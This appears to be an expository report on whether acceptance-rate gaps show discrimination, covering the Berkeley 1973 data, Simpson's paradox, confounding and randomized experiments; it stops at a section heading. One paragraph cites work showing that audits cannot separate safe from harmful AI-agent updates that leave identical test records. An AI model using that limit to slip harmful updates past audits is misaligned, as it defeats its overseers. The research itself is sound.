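# Whether acceptance rates can show discrimination: causal models that fit the same figures, and what random assignment would reveal

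## Acceptance rates, causal models and what it means to identify a cause

A group's acceptance rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision, such as admission to a university, release before trial or a callback from an employer. Acceptance rates often differ between men and women, or between racial groups, and any such difference is a disparity. Discrimination is narrower than disparity and means that the decision-maker treats otherwise equal applicants differently because of their group. The textbook case is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when women had a lower acceptance rate than men and people disagreed about whether anyone had treated the women unfairly.

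Anyone with a table of the decisions can compute a disparity in acceptance rates, but determining whether discrimination produced it requires causal inference, the study of what follows from interventions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those that suffice for describing associations. Disputes over a particular disparity are often about those assumptions.

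### What the question can mean

The question of whether a group with a low acceptance rate suffered discrimination can mean three things. The first is whether the decision-maker used the group label, so that the same application would have received a different decision if it had listed another sex or race. The second is whether equally qualified people fared differently, for whatever reason. The third and broadest is whether membership of the group lowers a person's chance of acceptance in any way, including through its effect on schooling many years earlier. Economists have mostly studied use of the label, while sociologists and legal scholars have long argued for the broader meanings.

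Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, fit all of these into one scheme. Direct discrimination, their term for use of the label, occurs when two people from different groups get different decisions even though they look the same to the decision-maker in every other respect. Total discrimination is a difference in decisions between equally qualified members of two groups, where the researcher chooses what counts as a qualification. If the researcher counts everything in the file, total discrimination is the same as direct discrimination. If the researcher ignores qualifications and treats all applicants as equal at the outset, it is the raw disparity. The raw disparity measures the effect of membership by every route only if nothing else affects both membership and acceptance and the groups do not differ in who chooses to apply.

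In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., heard in 1970, the US Supreme Court found a policy discriminatory even though it applied the same rule to Black and white employees. The company required a high school diploma for certain transfers between jobs. The diploma had no bearing on whether an employee could do the work, and Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in secondary education. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is unequal treatment because of group membership, from disparate impact, which is a neutral-looking rule that falls harder on one group without a business need. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) puts this distinction in causal terms. Disparate treatment concerns the direct effect of the group on the decision, while disparate impact also includes effects through other variables.

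Bohren and colleagues give an invented medical case in which three economists study the same cancer screening programme and reach different conclusions. A nurse takes down each patient's history, and a physician reads the nurse's notes and decides whether to recommend screening. The first economist arranges for Black and white patients to have identical notes, and finds that physicians recommend screening somewhat less often for white patients. The second gives the patients identical histories to tell the nurse, and finds that physicians recommend screening slightly more often for white patients, because nurses write up white patients' histories in more serious language. The third screens a random set of patients to learn who has cancer. Among patients with the same cancer status, white patients are much more likely to get a recommendation, since Black patients less often know their family's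 medical history. None of the economists made a mistake. Their conclusions differ because each compared patients who were equal in a different respect.

### Causal models and their diagrams

Notation helps distinguish such claims. S stands for the applicant's group, here sex, with S = 0 for men and S = 1 for women. D is the department the person applies to. A is the decision, with A = 1 for acceptance. U stands for anything that affects these variables but is missing from the records, such as preparation, interests or the impression an interview made. The acceptance rate of women is P(A = 1 | S = 1), where the bar means "among those with".

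A causal model is a set of instructions for generating data. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, liken it to a computer program that starts from random numbers and works out one variable after another. For graduate admissions, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, begin with a program of three lines:

```
S = f(U1)
D = g(S, U2)
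A = h(S, D, U3)
```

Chance determines the applicant's sex. Sex and some unrecorded personal factors determine the department. The decision depends on sex, department and further unrecorded factors. The functions f, g and h can take any form, and in this version the three U terms are independent of one another.

The diagram of a model has an arrow from each recorded variable to every variable whose rule uses it. Here the arrows are S → D, D → A and S → A. Someone who thinks that admissions committees ignore sex would erase S → A. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be nil, whereas a missing arrow rules one out, so a diagram's assumptions lie in the arrows it omits.

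Department is a mediator in this diagram because sex may affect admission through the choice of department, along S → D → A. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Suppose good mathematical preparation leads people to apply to certain departments and also makes committees more likely to admit them. Preparation is then a confounder of D and A, and the diagram needs an unrecorded variable U with arrows into both.

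Comparing people with the same value of a confounder removes a misleading association, but doing the same with a mediator removes part of the effect itself. A variable can mediate one relation and be confounded in another. Department may mediate the effect of sex on admission and also share a hidden cause with admission. This possibility makes the Berkeley figures hard to interpret.

Confounding can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe a hypothetical automated system for firing teachers. It fires 5.8 percent of teachers with weak classes and the same percentage of those with strong classes, so the raw disparity is zero. But the school's neighbourhood affects both how strong the class is and whether the teacher is fired. In rich neighbourhoods, the system fires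 a quarter of the teachers with weak classes, but weak classes are uncommon there, which keeps the overall firing rate for such teachers down. If the authorities gave every teacher a weak class, 13 percent would lose their jobs, compared with 4.4 percent if they gave every teacher a strong one.

### Observing and intervening

Those last two percentages describe an intervention, in which someone sets the level of the class instead of recording the level that occurs on its own. Statisticians write do(D = d) for an intervention that sets the department D to a particular department d. An example from Hardt and Recht, scaled up to 1,800 people, shows how much the results of an intervention can differ from what is observed without one.

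Half of the 1,800 people exercise regularly, and none of them is overweight or has heart disease. Of the 900 who do not exercise, a third are overweight and, independently, a third have heart disease. So 300 people are overweight, and 100 of them, or 1 in 3, have heart disease. In the whole population, 300 of the 1,800 have heart disease, or 1 in 6. An observer is right to expect a higher risk in an overweight person, because only people who do not exercise are overweight.

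Now make everybody overweight and leave the other rules alone. In the program, this means replacing the line that works out weight with one that reads "overweight = yes". Half the people still exercise, a third of the others still get heart disease, and the rate stays at 1 in 6. In symbols:

- P(heart disease | overweight) = 1/3
- P(heart disease | do(overweight)) = 1/6

Weight has no effect on heart disease in this model. Exercise is a confounder and accounts for the whole association.

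Hardt and Recht then reverse one arrow, so that weight affects exercise. A third of people are overweight by chance, half of those exercise, and nobody else does. As before, a third of people who do not exercise get heart disease, and nobody who exercises does. Overweight people in this population have a 1 in 6 risk of heart disease, and making everyone overweight would also produce a rate of 1 in 6. The observed rate therefore matches the rate under intervention, but we need to know the model to know that.

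### Identification

A survey would quickly distinguish those two populations, since a sixth of the people are overweight in one and a third in the other. Figures for each department would likewise distinguish two imaginary universities in Plečko and Bareinboim, each with an acceptance rate 14 percentage points higher for men. At one, the committees ignore sex. They accept 80 percent of applicants in the sciences and 10 percent in arts and humanities, and men apply to the sciences more often. At the other, the committees ignore department and accept 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women.

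The serious difficulty begins with causal models that are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same distribution of the recorded data. The exercise example can supply a pair. Go back to the model in which exercise drives both weight and heart disease, and suppose that nobody recorded exercise. The records then look like this:

| | Heart disease | No heart disease | Total |
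|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Not overweight | 200 | 1,300 | 1,500 |

A rival model leaves out exercise. In it, one person in six is overweight by chance, and being overweight raises the probability of heart disease from 2/15 to 1/3. The rival model and the exercise model give the same expected count in every cell of the table. But if someone made all 1,800 people overweight, the rival model predicts 600 cases of heart disease and the exercise model predicts 300.

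A quantity is identified if every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. This table does not identify the effect of weight on heart disease, at least if we allow that weight may matter and that weight and heart disease may share an unrecorded cause. Under the formal definition in Makhlouf and colleagues, we can prove that a quantity is unidentifiable by finding two models with the same diagram of recorded variables and the same probabilities, but different values for the quantity. If two models fit the data but give different answers, collecting more of the same data cannot show which is right.

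This is a separate problem from sampling error. In a survey of 18 people, the proportions could easily be wrong by chance, and a bigger survey would reduce that error. A test of statistical significance also deals with chance, by assessing whether it could have produced a gap of a given size. With 18 million people, the analyst would know the two rates of heart disease very exactly, and both models would still predict them. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions. The theorem applies when the analyst makes no causal assumptions, but an analyst willing to defend a causal diagram can often compute an effect from observational data.

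Measuring another variable can help where surveying more people cannot. Had the survey asked about exercise, it would have shown that among people who do not exercise, heart disease is equally common in the overweight (100 of 300) and the rest (200 of 600). An analyst could then conclude that weight has no effect, provided that exercise is not itself a result of weight and there is no other hidden cause. Data on these three variables cannot confirm both conditions. Hardt and Recht warn that measuring ever more variables does not reliably solve this problem, because the analyst then needs a credible causal model of all of them, and adjusting for the wrong ones makes the estimate worse.

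### Why random assignment helps

Confounding requires an arrow into the supposed cause from something that also affects the outcome. If a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, nothing else influences who gets it. Random assignment therefore removes every arrow into the assigned variable and leaves the arrows out of it in place, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance is an effect of the assignment. If experimenters could assign weight at random, the exercise model predicts that they would find heart disease in 1 in 6 people in both halves of the trial. The rival model predicts 1 in 3 in one half and 2 in 15 in the other. The experiment could therefore distinguish the two models, which no survey of weight and heart disease could do.

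Random assignment can even reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug with which 74 percent of the patients who take it survive, against 32 percent of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25 percent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 percent would. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug therefore goes mostly to patients with good prospects. A trial that assigned the drug at random would break this link and find survival rates of 25 percent with the drug and 40 percent without it, give or take sampling error.

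A randomized experiment identifies the effect of whatever the experimenter assigns. Experimenters cannot randomly assign an applicant's sex, but they can assign the name on a file or, at least in principle, the department that considers it. Their choice determines which meaning of the original question the experiment answers. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in a later version of *Systemic Discrimination*, show this with real hiring managers. They randomly put male or female names on invented CVs and used a language model to write a recommendation letter for each. When male and female applicants came with the same letters, the ones written for men, the differences in hiring prospects and wages were not statistically significant. When each applicant came with the letter written for a person of that sex, the managers rated the men as substantially more likely hires and gave them wages 21 percent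 higher. A study that varied only the name would have found little difference in how the managers treated men and women, and would have missed the gap that arose when the language model knew the applicant's sex. The experiment does not show how large the gap would be with letters from human referees.

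## Berkeley graduate admissions, 1973

Berkeley's graduate departments received 12,763 complete applications for the autumn quarter of 1973. They accepted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Eugene Hammel, an anthropologist and associate dean of the Graduate Division, investigated the gap with the statistician Peter Bickel and William O'Connell of the division's data processing staff. They published *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* in 1975, and statistics teachers have used it ever since.

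Many retellings add a lawsuit. Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart* says Berkeley had to go to court over these figures, and *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) repeats the story. There seems to have been no such case. The blog post *In 1973, UC Berkeley was sued for gender bias* (2022) corrects the claim in its title. Its author searched for the court's opinion, found no trace of a suit, and quotes Bickel's recollection that the associate dean "thought that the university might be sued". Women did sue the university's regents over hiring and employment at Berkeley, and a federal judge ruled on motions to dismiss that suit in *League of Academic Women v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (1972), more than a year before the admissions in question. Later writers may have mistakenly connected that suit to the admissions figures. Bickel and colleagues mention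 another worry in a note, that federal agencies would have felt justified in withholding research money on the raw figures alone.

### The tests

Bickel and colleagues used "bias" to mean a statistically significant association between an applicant's sex and the admission decision. They used "discrimination" to mean that sex influenced the decision even though sex had no bearing on the applicant's qualifications. Bias in their sense can exist without discrimination.

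"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions" starts from two assumptions. The first is that men and women who apply to the same field do not differ in intelligence, skill, qualifications, promise or anything else that a committee may properly consider. Without this assumption, a difference in acceptance rates could reflect a difference between the applicants. The paper considers checking it against examination scores and undergraduate grades, but describes enormous practical difficulties and takes it as given. The second assumption is that the proportion of women among a field's applicants has no important connection with other factors in admission, such as how hard the field is to enter.

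If both assumptions hold, men and women should be equally likely to get in. The university accepted 41 percent of all applicants. At that rate it would have accepted 1,771 women, but it accepted 1,494, a shortfall of 277 that would almost never occur by chance.

Because departments make the admissions decisions, "Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions" next looks for the departments responsible for the campus-wide shortfall of 277 women. It excludes 16 of the 101 departments, which either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the remaining 85, four accepted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six others accepted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. These departmental figures do not account for the shortfall of 277.

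Even the bias in the four suspected departments was doubtful, because testing 85 departments will produce some extreme results by chance. The department with the strongest apparent bias against women had a result that chance would produce only 69 times in 100,000 in a single department picked blindly. But the probability of finding at least one result that extreme among 85 departments is about 6 percent. For the department with the strongest apparent bias against men, the corresponding probability is 0.2 percent.

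The second assumption was false. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be hard to get into. Across the 85 departments, weighted by size, the correlation between the share of men among applicants and the acceptance rate was 0.56.

"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" therefore recalculated the expected number of women admitted one department at a time, multiplying the number of women who applied to each department by its acceptance rate for all applicants. If 100 women applied to a department that accepted half of its applicants, the expected number was 50. The total for 96 departments was 1,433 women, and the actual number admitted was 1,493. The earlier calculation had shown a shortfall of 277 women, but this one showed a surplus of 60. Chance would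 produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about three times in a thousand. For the four previous years, the same calculation gave results ranging from a shortfall of four women to a surplus of 25, all well within the range of chance.

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women, and that 1973 showed a small bias in women's favour. They also pointed out that opposite biases can cancel in the pooled figure. If one department unfairly rejected 50 women and another accepted 50 too many, the pooled figure would show no bias. To guard against this, they added up each department's results over five years. Two of 94 units stood out for accepting too few women, one by 16 and the other by 40, and two for accepting too few men, by 50 in all. Bickel and colleagues suspected that in one of the units short of women, a drive to recruit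 minority students, most of whom were men, had temporarily lowered the women's share.

### Simpson's paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when someone divides the population into parts. Bickel and colleagues illustrated it with two invented departments, machismatics and social warfare, both of which treat men and women exactly alike:

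| Department | Men applied | Men accepted | Women applied | Women accepted | Rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Social warfare | 150 | 50 | 450 | 150 | 33% |
| Both | 550 | 250 | 650 | 250 | men 45%, women 38% |

A university with only these two departments would accept 45 percent of men and 38 percent of women. It would accept 21 fewer women than expected if both sexes had the same acceptance rate. By the usual test, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

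The explanation is that a group's overall acceptance rate is an average of the departments' rates, and each group's own choices set the weights. In the notation of S for sex, D for department and A for the decision:

```
P(A = 1 | S = s) = sum over d of  P(A = 1 | D = d, S = s) × P(D = d | S = s)
```

The sum for men is 0.73 × 1/2 + 0.27 × 1/3, since 73 percent of them applied to machismatics. The sum for women is 0.31 × 1/2 + 0.69 × 1/3. The acceptance rates in the two sums are the same, and only the weights differ. If men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, their overall acceptance rates would also have been equal.

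This arithmetic shows how both sets of figures can be correct, but not which set bears on discrimination. Department is a mediator, so holding it fixed removes part of the effect of sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends holding it fixed here because questions of discrimination often concern one causal path rather than the total effect. Its example is a Black job candidate who lacks qualifications because earlier discrimination denied her the chance to acquire them. To find out whether this employer discriminated, we ask whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had been white with the same qualifications. The difference in her chances is called the natural direct effect.

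The computer scientist Judea Pearl described the equivalent for Berkeley, in a passage that Bhadane and colleagues quote. Every woman would keep her choice of department but change "female" to "male" on the application form. The natural direct effect is the resulting change in the women's acceptance rate. If nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the admission decision, we can calculate this effect from the published figures by applying each department's acceptance rate for men to the women who applied there.

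### The six largest departments

Textbooks usually print the figures for the six largest departments, labelled A to F, which received a little over a third of the applications. Peng Ding gives the raw counts in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Some copies of the table list 520 male applicants to department B and a 60 percent acceptance rate, but the correct counts are 353 accepted out of 560, or 63 percent.

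| Department | Men applied | Men accepted | Women applied | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) |
| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) |

Across the six departments combined, men's acceptance rate is 14 points higher than women's, a wider gap than for the whole campus. But women have the higher rate in four of the departments, and in the other two, C and E, they trail by 3 or 4 points. The difference is statistically significant only in department A, where women's rate is 20 points higher.

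It is tempting to ask for a single number that sums up the department-level comparison. One way is to give men and women the same imaginary spread of applications across departments and leave the acceptance rates as they are. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a teaching page that draws on a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, the spread is that of all 4,526 applicants together. The men's average comes to 39 percent and the women's to 43 percent. But one could equally use the women's own spread or the men's, and the counts then give quite different answers:

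| Spread of applications | Men's rates give | Women's rates give | Women's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As for all applicants | 38.73% | 43.00% | 4.3 |
| As for women | 30.25% | 30.35% | 0.1 |
| As for men | 44.52% | 51.62% | 7.1 |

Department A accounts for most of the variation. It received 31 percent of the men's applications and only 6 percent of the women's, so the women's 20-point lead there counts heavily in the average weighted by men's applications and very little in the one weighted by women's. Without department A, whether women lead or trail depends on the weights. They lead by 0.1 points when departments are weighted by all applications and by 1.2 points when weighted by men's, but trail by 1.2 points when weighted by women's.

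Each of the three averages is a legitimate answer to a different question. Weighting departments by the women's spread of applications corresponds to Pearl's experiment with the application forms. If there is no hidden common cause, relabelling all 1,835 women as men would have reduced the number of them admitted, 557, by about two. Weighting by the men's spread corresponds to relabelling the men as women, which on the same assumption would have led to about 190 more of them being admitted. The first calculation is better suited to judging whether the women who applied lost out, and it shows practically no difference. Someone who asks whether any department treated the sexes differently should examine each department separately, because the near-zero total combines a surplus of 22 women in department A with shortfalls of 17 and 15 in departments C and E.

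### Whether the applicants were equally qualified

Every comparison so far has relied on the assumption that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified. The admissions data contain no measure of qualifications, so they cannot be used to test this assumption.

Suppose that an engineering department accepts 100 of 200 men and 10 of 20 women, so the acceptance rates are equal. Women who applied to study engineering in 1973 had probably met discouragement, and perhaps only the strongest persisted. Suppose also that 100 of the men and 16 of the women were well qualified, and that the department accepted only well-qualified applicants. Then it accepted every well-qualified man but rejected 6 of the 16 well-qualified women, and the equal rates would be a sign of discrimination against women. If the women were less well prepared than the men, equal rates would instead suggest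 that the department favoured the women.

The same doubt applies to department A, because its counts fit two explanations. Bickel and colleagues thought that most of the departments that favoured women were trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of women in their fields, and the 108 women who applied to department A may have benefited from such a policy. They may also have been stronger applicants than the 825 men, in which case their 20-point lead in acceptance rate could be fair, or even too small.

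The *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* (1970), written by Berkeley professors five years before the article in *Science*, compares admissions by department for 1969. Women made 31 percent of the formal applications and received 29 percent of the places. The two shares were close in most departments, and the departments where they were far apart had fewer than ten applicants. The subcommittee regretted that it had no information on the applicants' ability, and recommended a study using undergraduate grades and ratings from the professors who had recommended the applicants. Bickel and colleagues had many more statistical tests available, but they still had no grades or ratings.

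Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found that, within departments, women's acceptance rates were on the whole no lower than men's. Their further claim that the committees did not discriminate holds if the men and women applying to each department were equally good. They acknowledged that they needed this assumption and called it "clearly false in its most extensive sense", because men and women had not had the same preparation for every field, above all in mathematics.

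### Kruskal's objection

The statistician William Kruskal raised a further difficulty in an exchange with Bickel, which Fairley and Mosteller included in a 1977 book. As Bhadane and colleagues summarise it, comparing men and women within departments leads to wrong conclusions if something unrecorded affects both the department people choose and their chance of acceptance. An applicant's state of residence could be such a factor, because Californians might prefer certain departments and a state university might be more likely to admit them.

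An invented example shows how this can hide discrimination. In it, 400 men and 400 women apply to a university with two departments, and half of each sex live in California. Both departments prefer Californians, and in both a woman's chance of acceptance is always 10 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place.

| Department and residence | Men applied | Men accepted | Women applied | Women accepted |
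|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Californians | 180 | 144 (80%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| First, others | 120 | 36 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| **First, total** | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Second, Californians | 20 | 14 (70%) | 120 | 72 (60%) |
| Second, others | 80 | 16 (20%) | 180 | 18 (10%) |
| **Second, total** | 100 | 30 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |

An analyst without the residence column sees only each department's totals, which resemble the earlier example of machismatics and social warfare. Each department accepts men and women at the same rate, and the overall gap of 15 points seems to come entirely from which departments people applied to.

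Differences in who applies to each department hide the discrimination. Men mostly apply to the first department and women to the second, but Californians of either sex are more inclined than others to apply to the first. The women who apply to the first department are therefore especially likely to be Californians. 80 percent of them are, compared with 60 percent of the men. Likewise, the men who apply to the second department are especially likely to come from elsewhere. Only 20 percent of them are Californians, compared with 40 percent of the women. In both departments, the women benefit from being more often Californian, which exactly offsets the 10 points they lose for being women.

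Across all applicants in this example, men and women are equally likely to be Californians. The imbalance appears only when the analyst splits them by department to remove the influence of department choice. Kruskal's objection therefore applies even if the men and women who apply to the university are equally qualified on average, because those who apply to the same department may not be. With other numbers, comparing applicants within departments could make fair committees look biased.

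Residence is only an example, and mathematical preparation could have the same effect. Bickel and colleagues wrote that mathematical preparation determines which fields a student can enter. They used this point to explain why men and women apply to different departments, but did not apply it to comparisons within departments.

Pearl later cited the exchange when he cautioned against simply comparing applicants within departments. Bhadane and colleagues, whose own analysis allows for a hidden common cause, report that most of the algorithmic fairness literature that borrows the Berkeley example still assumes there is none. An experiment that assigned applicants to departments at random would break the link between residence and department, but no such experiment took place. For the objection to apply at Berkeley, a hidden factor would have to be strong enough, and distributed in the right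 way, to offset discrimination in many departments at once. Kruskal's argument shows that this is possible, but we cannot tell from the admissions figures alone how likely it was.

### Whether the choice of department was itself unfair

Even if the committees were fair, women had a lower chance of getting into Berkeley, and Bickel and colleagues did not regard this as innocent. They placed the cause in earlier stages of education rather than in the admissions committees. In their closing summary, they wrote that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that are more crowded and less well funded, with lower completion rates and often poorer job prospects.

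"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" suggests that the crowding arose partly because people who lacked the mathematics for their preferred subject applied to other departments, which added to the competition there. Fields that required more undergraduate mathematics tended to accept a larger share of their applicants, with a correlation of 0.38 across 83 programmes. Students in the humanities and social sciences also took longer to finish, so fewer places came free each year. A girl who dropped mathematics at school could therefore face worse odds at graduate school ten years later, even if no one on the admissions committee considered her sex.

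Whether this is discrimination depends on what the word means. In the narrow sense, where the decision-maker uses the applicant's sex, it is not, and comparing acceptance rates within departments is the right test. Bickel and colleagues had a practical reason to distinguish this kind of discrimination from unequal treatment elsewhere: a remedy has to target the place where the unequal treatment occurs. Reforming committees that are already fair would achieve little, but the university could press schools to prepare girls and boys equally.

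In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Loftus and colleagues accept that the decisions within departments look fair, but argue that we can still judge the outcome unfair because of what caused men and women to choose different departments. Retellings of the case often explain Simpson's paradox but omit this argument. If discrimination is defined broadly, it includes the effect of sex on admission through choice of department as well as the direct effect, so adjusting for department removes part of the injustice from the figures. The raw gap of almost 10 percentage points then becomes relevant again, although it excludes people who gave up before applying.

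A defender of the narrow view can reply that people are entitled to prefer English to engineering, and that a difference in preferences is not itself wrong. This reply has some force, because the admissions data record which departments people chose but not why. Saying that women were "shunted" is a causal claim, so it needs evidence from outside the table. "Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions" cited research then under way at Berkeley on how drastically mathematics screened women out.

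There is also evidence that some of the steering happened at Berkeley itself, so the unfairness may not have been confined to earlier schooling. Women told the Berkeley subcommittee that they had switched to their second-choice fields after warnings that they would not find work in their first choice. One recalled that someone had contacted her parents and told them they were foolish to let her continue in physics or nuclear engineering. Some departments apparently told women applicants that the preferred candidate was "the highly intelligent young man".

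The subcommittee's questionnaire gives a milder impression. Of about 560 current and former women graduate students who replied, some 330 remembered being advised to apply to graduate school and 16 remembered being advised not to. Almost none thought they had had trouble getting in. But all of them had applied and been accepted, so the questionnaire left out women who never applied because they had been discouraged. The subcommittee had no reliable data on how often departments deterred women from formally applying, by letter or in an interview, and the admissions figures leave those women out too.

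## Three causal models with the same acceptance rates, and the experiments that separate them

The Berkeley records cannot settle which account of the admissions is right. With an invented university, we can decide how it admits people and then see what its records would look like. Zaman and Salahuddin (2020), in *Causality, Confounding, and Simpson’s Paradox*, describe one with two departments and 2,000 applicants of each sex:

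| Department | Women applied | Women accepted | Men applied | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 200 | 160 (80%) | 1,800 | 1,080 (60%) |
| Humanities | 1,800 | 720 (40%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Both | 2,000 | 880 (44%) | 2,000 | 1,120 (56%) |

This is another case of Simpson's paradox, with the women's acceptance rate 20 percentage points higher than the men's in each department but 12 points lower overall. At least three causal models produce exactly this table. They differ in whether the committees favour women and whether an applicant's choice of department makes any difference.

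### Three ways to produce the table

In Model 1, the department model, the acceptance rates within each department reflect the actual effects of department and gender on admission. Engineering is easier to get into than Humanities, and both committees favour women by 20 percentage points. Women and men choose departments for reasons unrelated to their chances of admission.

Model 2, the score model, also comes from Zaman and Salahuddin. A computer makes every decision from a test score, ignoring sex and department. The score is the applicant's percentage chance of admission, so a score of 80 gives an 80 percent chance. Of the women, 200 score 80 and 1,800 score 40. Of the men, 1,800 score 60 and 200 score 20. Everyone who scores 60 or more applies to Engineering, and everyone else applies to Humanities.

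This report adds Model 3, the strength model. Applicants are either strong or weak, and 90 percent of the men but only 10 percent of the women are strong. Strong applicants choose Engineering and weak ones choose Humanities. Both departments accept 80 percent of strong women, 40 percent of weak women, 60 percent of strong men and 20 percent of weak men. The committees favour women as much as they do in the department model, but any given applicant has the same chance in either department.

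| Applicants | Accepted | Reason in Model 1 | Reason in Model 2 | Reason in Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 women in Engineering | 80% | Engineering's rate for women | They scored 80 | Any department's rate for strong women |
| 1,800 women in Humanities | 40% | Humanities' rate for women | They scored 40 | Any department's rate for weak women |
| 1,800 men in Engineering | 60% | Engineering's rate for men | They scored 60 | Any department's rate for strong men |
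| 200 men in Humanities | 20% | Humanities' rate for men | They scored 20 | Any department's rate for weak men |

With X for the score, Q for strength and the other letters as before, the three programs are:

```
Model 1 (department):  D = g(S, U1)    A = h(S, D, U2)
Model 2 (score):       X = f(S, U1)    D = g(X)    A = h(X, U2)
Model 3 (strength):    Q = f(S, U1)    D = g(Q)    A = h(S, Q, U2)
```

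Score and strength each affect both the choice of department and the decision, so they are hidden confounders of the kind Kruskal described in his objection to the Berkeley analysis.

The models predict different effects from reforms. If the university persuaded some women to apply to Engineering instead of Humanities, the department model predicts that each woman's chance of admission would rise from 40 to 80 percent. In the other two models, switching would not affect their chances. If the university instead hid applicants' sex from admissions decision-makers, women would lose their 20-point advantage in the department and strength models, but lose nothing in the score model.

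Zaman and Salahuddin recommend what the statistician David Freedman called "shoe leather", which means going to the university, talking to the staff and finding out how admissions work. An investigator who learned that a computer decides by test score would know to ask for the scores. But in this example every woman scored 80 or 40 and every man scored 60 or 20, so the investigator could not use them to check whether men and women with equal scores are treated equally. Zaman and Salahuddin chose these numbers for simplicity, and in real data men's and women's scores would overlap.

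### Why no reading of the rates can decide

An auditor who has only the table of acceptance rates cannot tell whether the university uses an applicant's sex in its decisions. The university does so in the department model but not in the score model, and both models produce the same table. Any fixed procedure that answers yes or no from the table, whether a significance test or a machine-learning system, therefore gives the same answer for both models and is wrong about one of them.

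Randomizing the answer does not help. If the auditor answers yes with probability p on seeing this table, the answer is wrong with probability p in the score model and 1 − p in the department model. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. An auditor who has to name the right model out of all three will be wrong at least two-thirds of the time in at least one model, because the three chances of success add up to 1.

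*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies this standard argument to updates of AI agents, where a safe update and a harmful one can leave identical test records. It also lets the auditor decline to answer. If the auditor declines with probability r, the two error probabilities add up to 1 − r, so the larger is at least (1 − r)/2. An auditor who declines a fifth of the time is still wrong at least 40 percent of the time in one of the two cases. Behera and Payal simulated 272 pairs, each with a safe update and a harmful update that had identical records. Each of the nine decision rules they tried made the same decisions for both updates in every pair.

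These are worst-case results. An auditor with good reason to think that few universities admit by test score alone could do better than a coin toss on average, but that reason would have to come from outside the table. Software that infers causal diagrams from data also needs outside assumptions. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three such programs on the same income dataset. The programs disagreed about paths that matter for fairness, and one might include a path that another omitted or left unresolved.

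### Assigning departments by lot

If departments were assigned at random, all 4,000 people would apply to the university as a whole, and a lottery would send half the women and half the men to each department. Each department would then consider 1,000 women and 1,000 men under its usual rule. The lottery would replace the line of the program that computes D, which makes it the intervention do(D = d).

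In the department model, the committees treat their new applicants as they treated the old ones. Engineering accepts 80 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men, and Humanities accepts 40 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men.

In the score model, each department receives 100 women who scored 80 and 900 who scored 40. It accepts 80 of the first group and 360 of the second, or 44 percent of the women. It also receives 900 men who scored 60 and 100 who scored 20. It accepts 540 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 56 percent of the men. The strength model gives the same results, because each department receives 100 strong and 900 weak women, and 900 strong and 100 weak men.

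The lottery therefore distinguishes the department model from the other two. If either of the others is true, the lottery also reverses the comparison within departments. Women led by 20 points in each department when applicants chose for themselves, but they trail by 12 under the lottery, although the admission rules are the same. This happens because the women who chose Engineering were the top tenth of all women applicants, while the men who chose it were the top nine-tenths of the men, and the lottery instead gives each department a cross-section of both sexes.

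In the score model the computer ignores sex, and in the strength model the committees favour women, so the new 12-point gap is not evidence that the committees prefer men.

### Assigning the stated sex by lot

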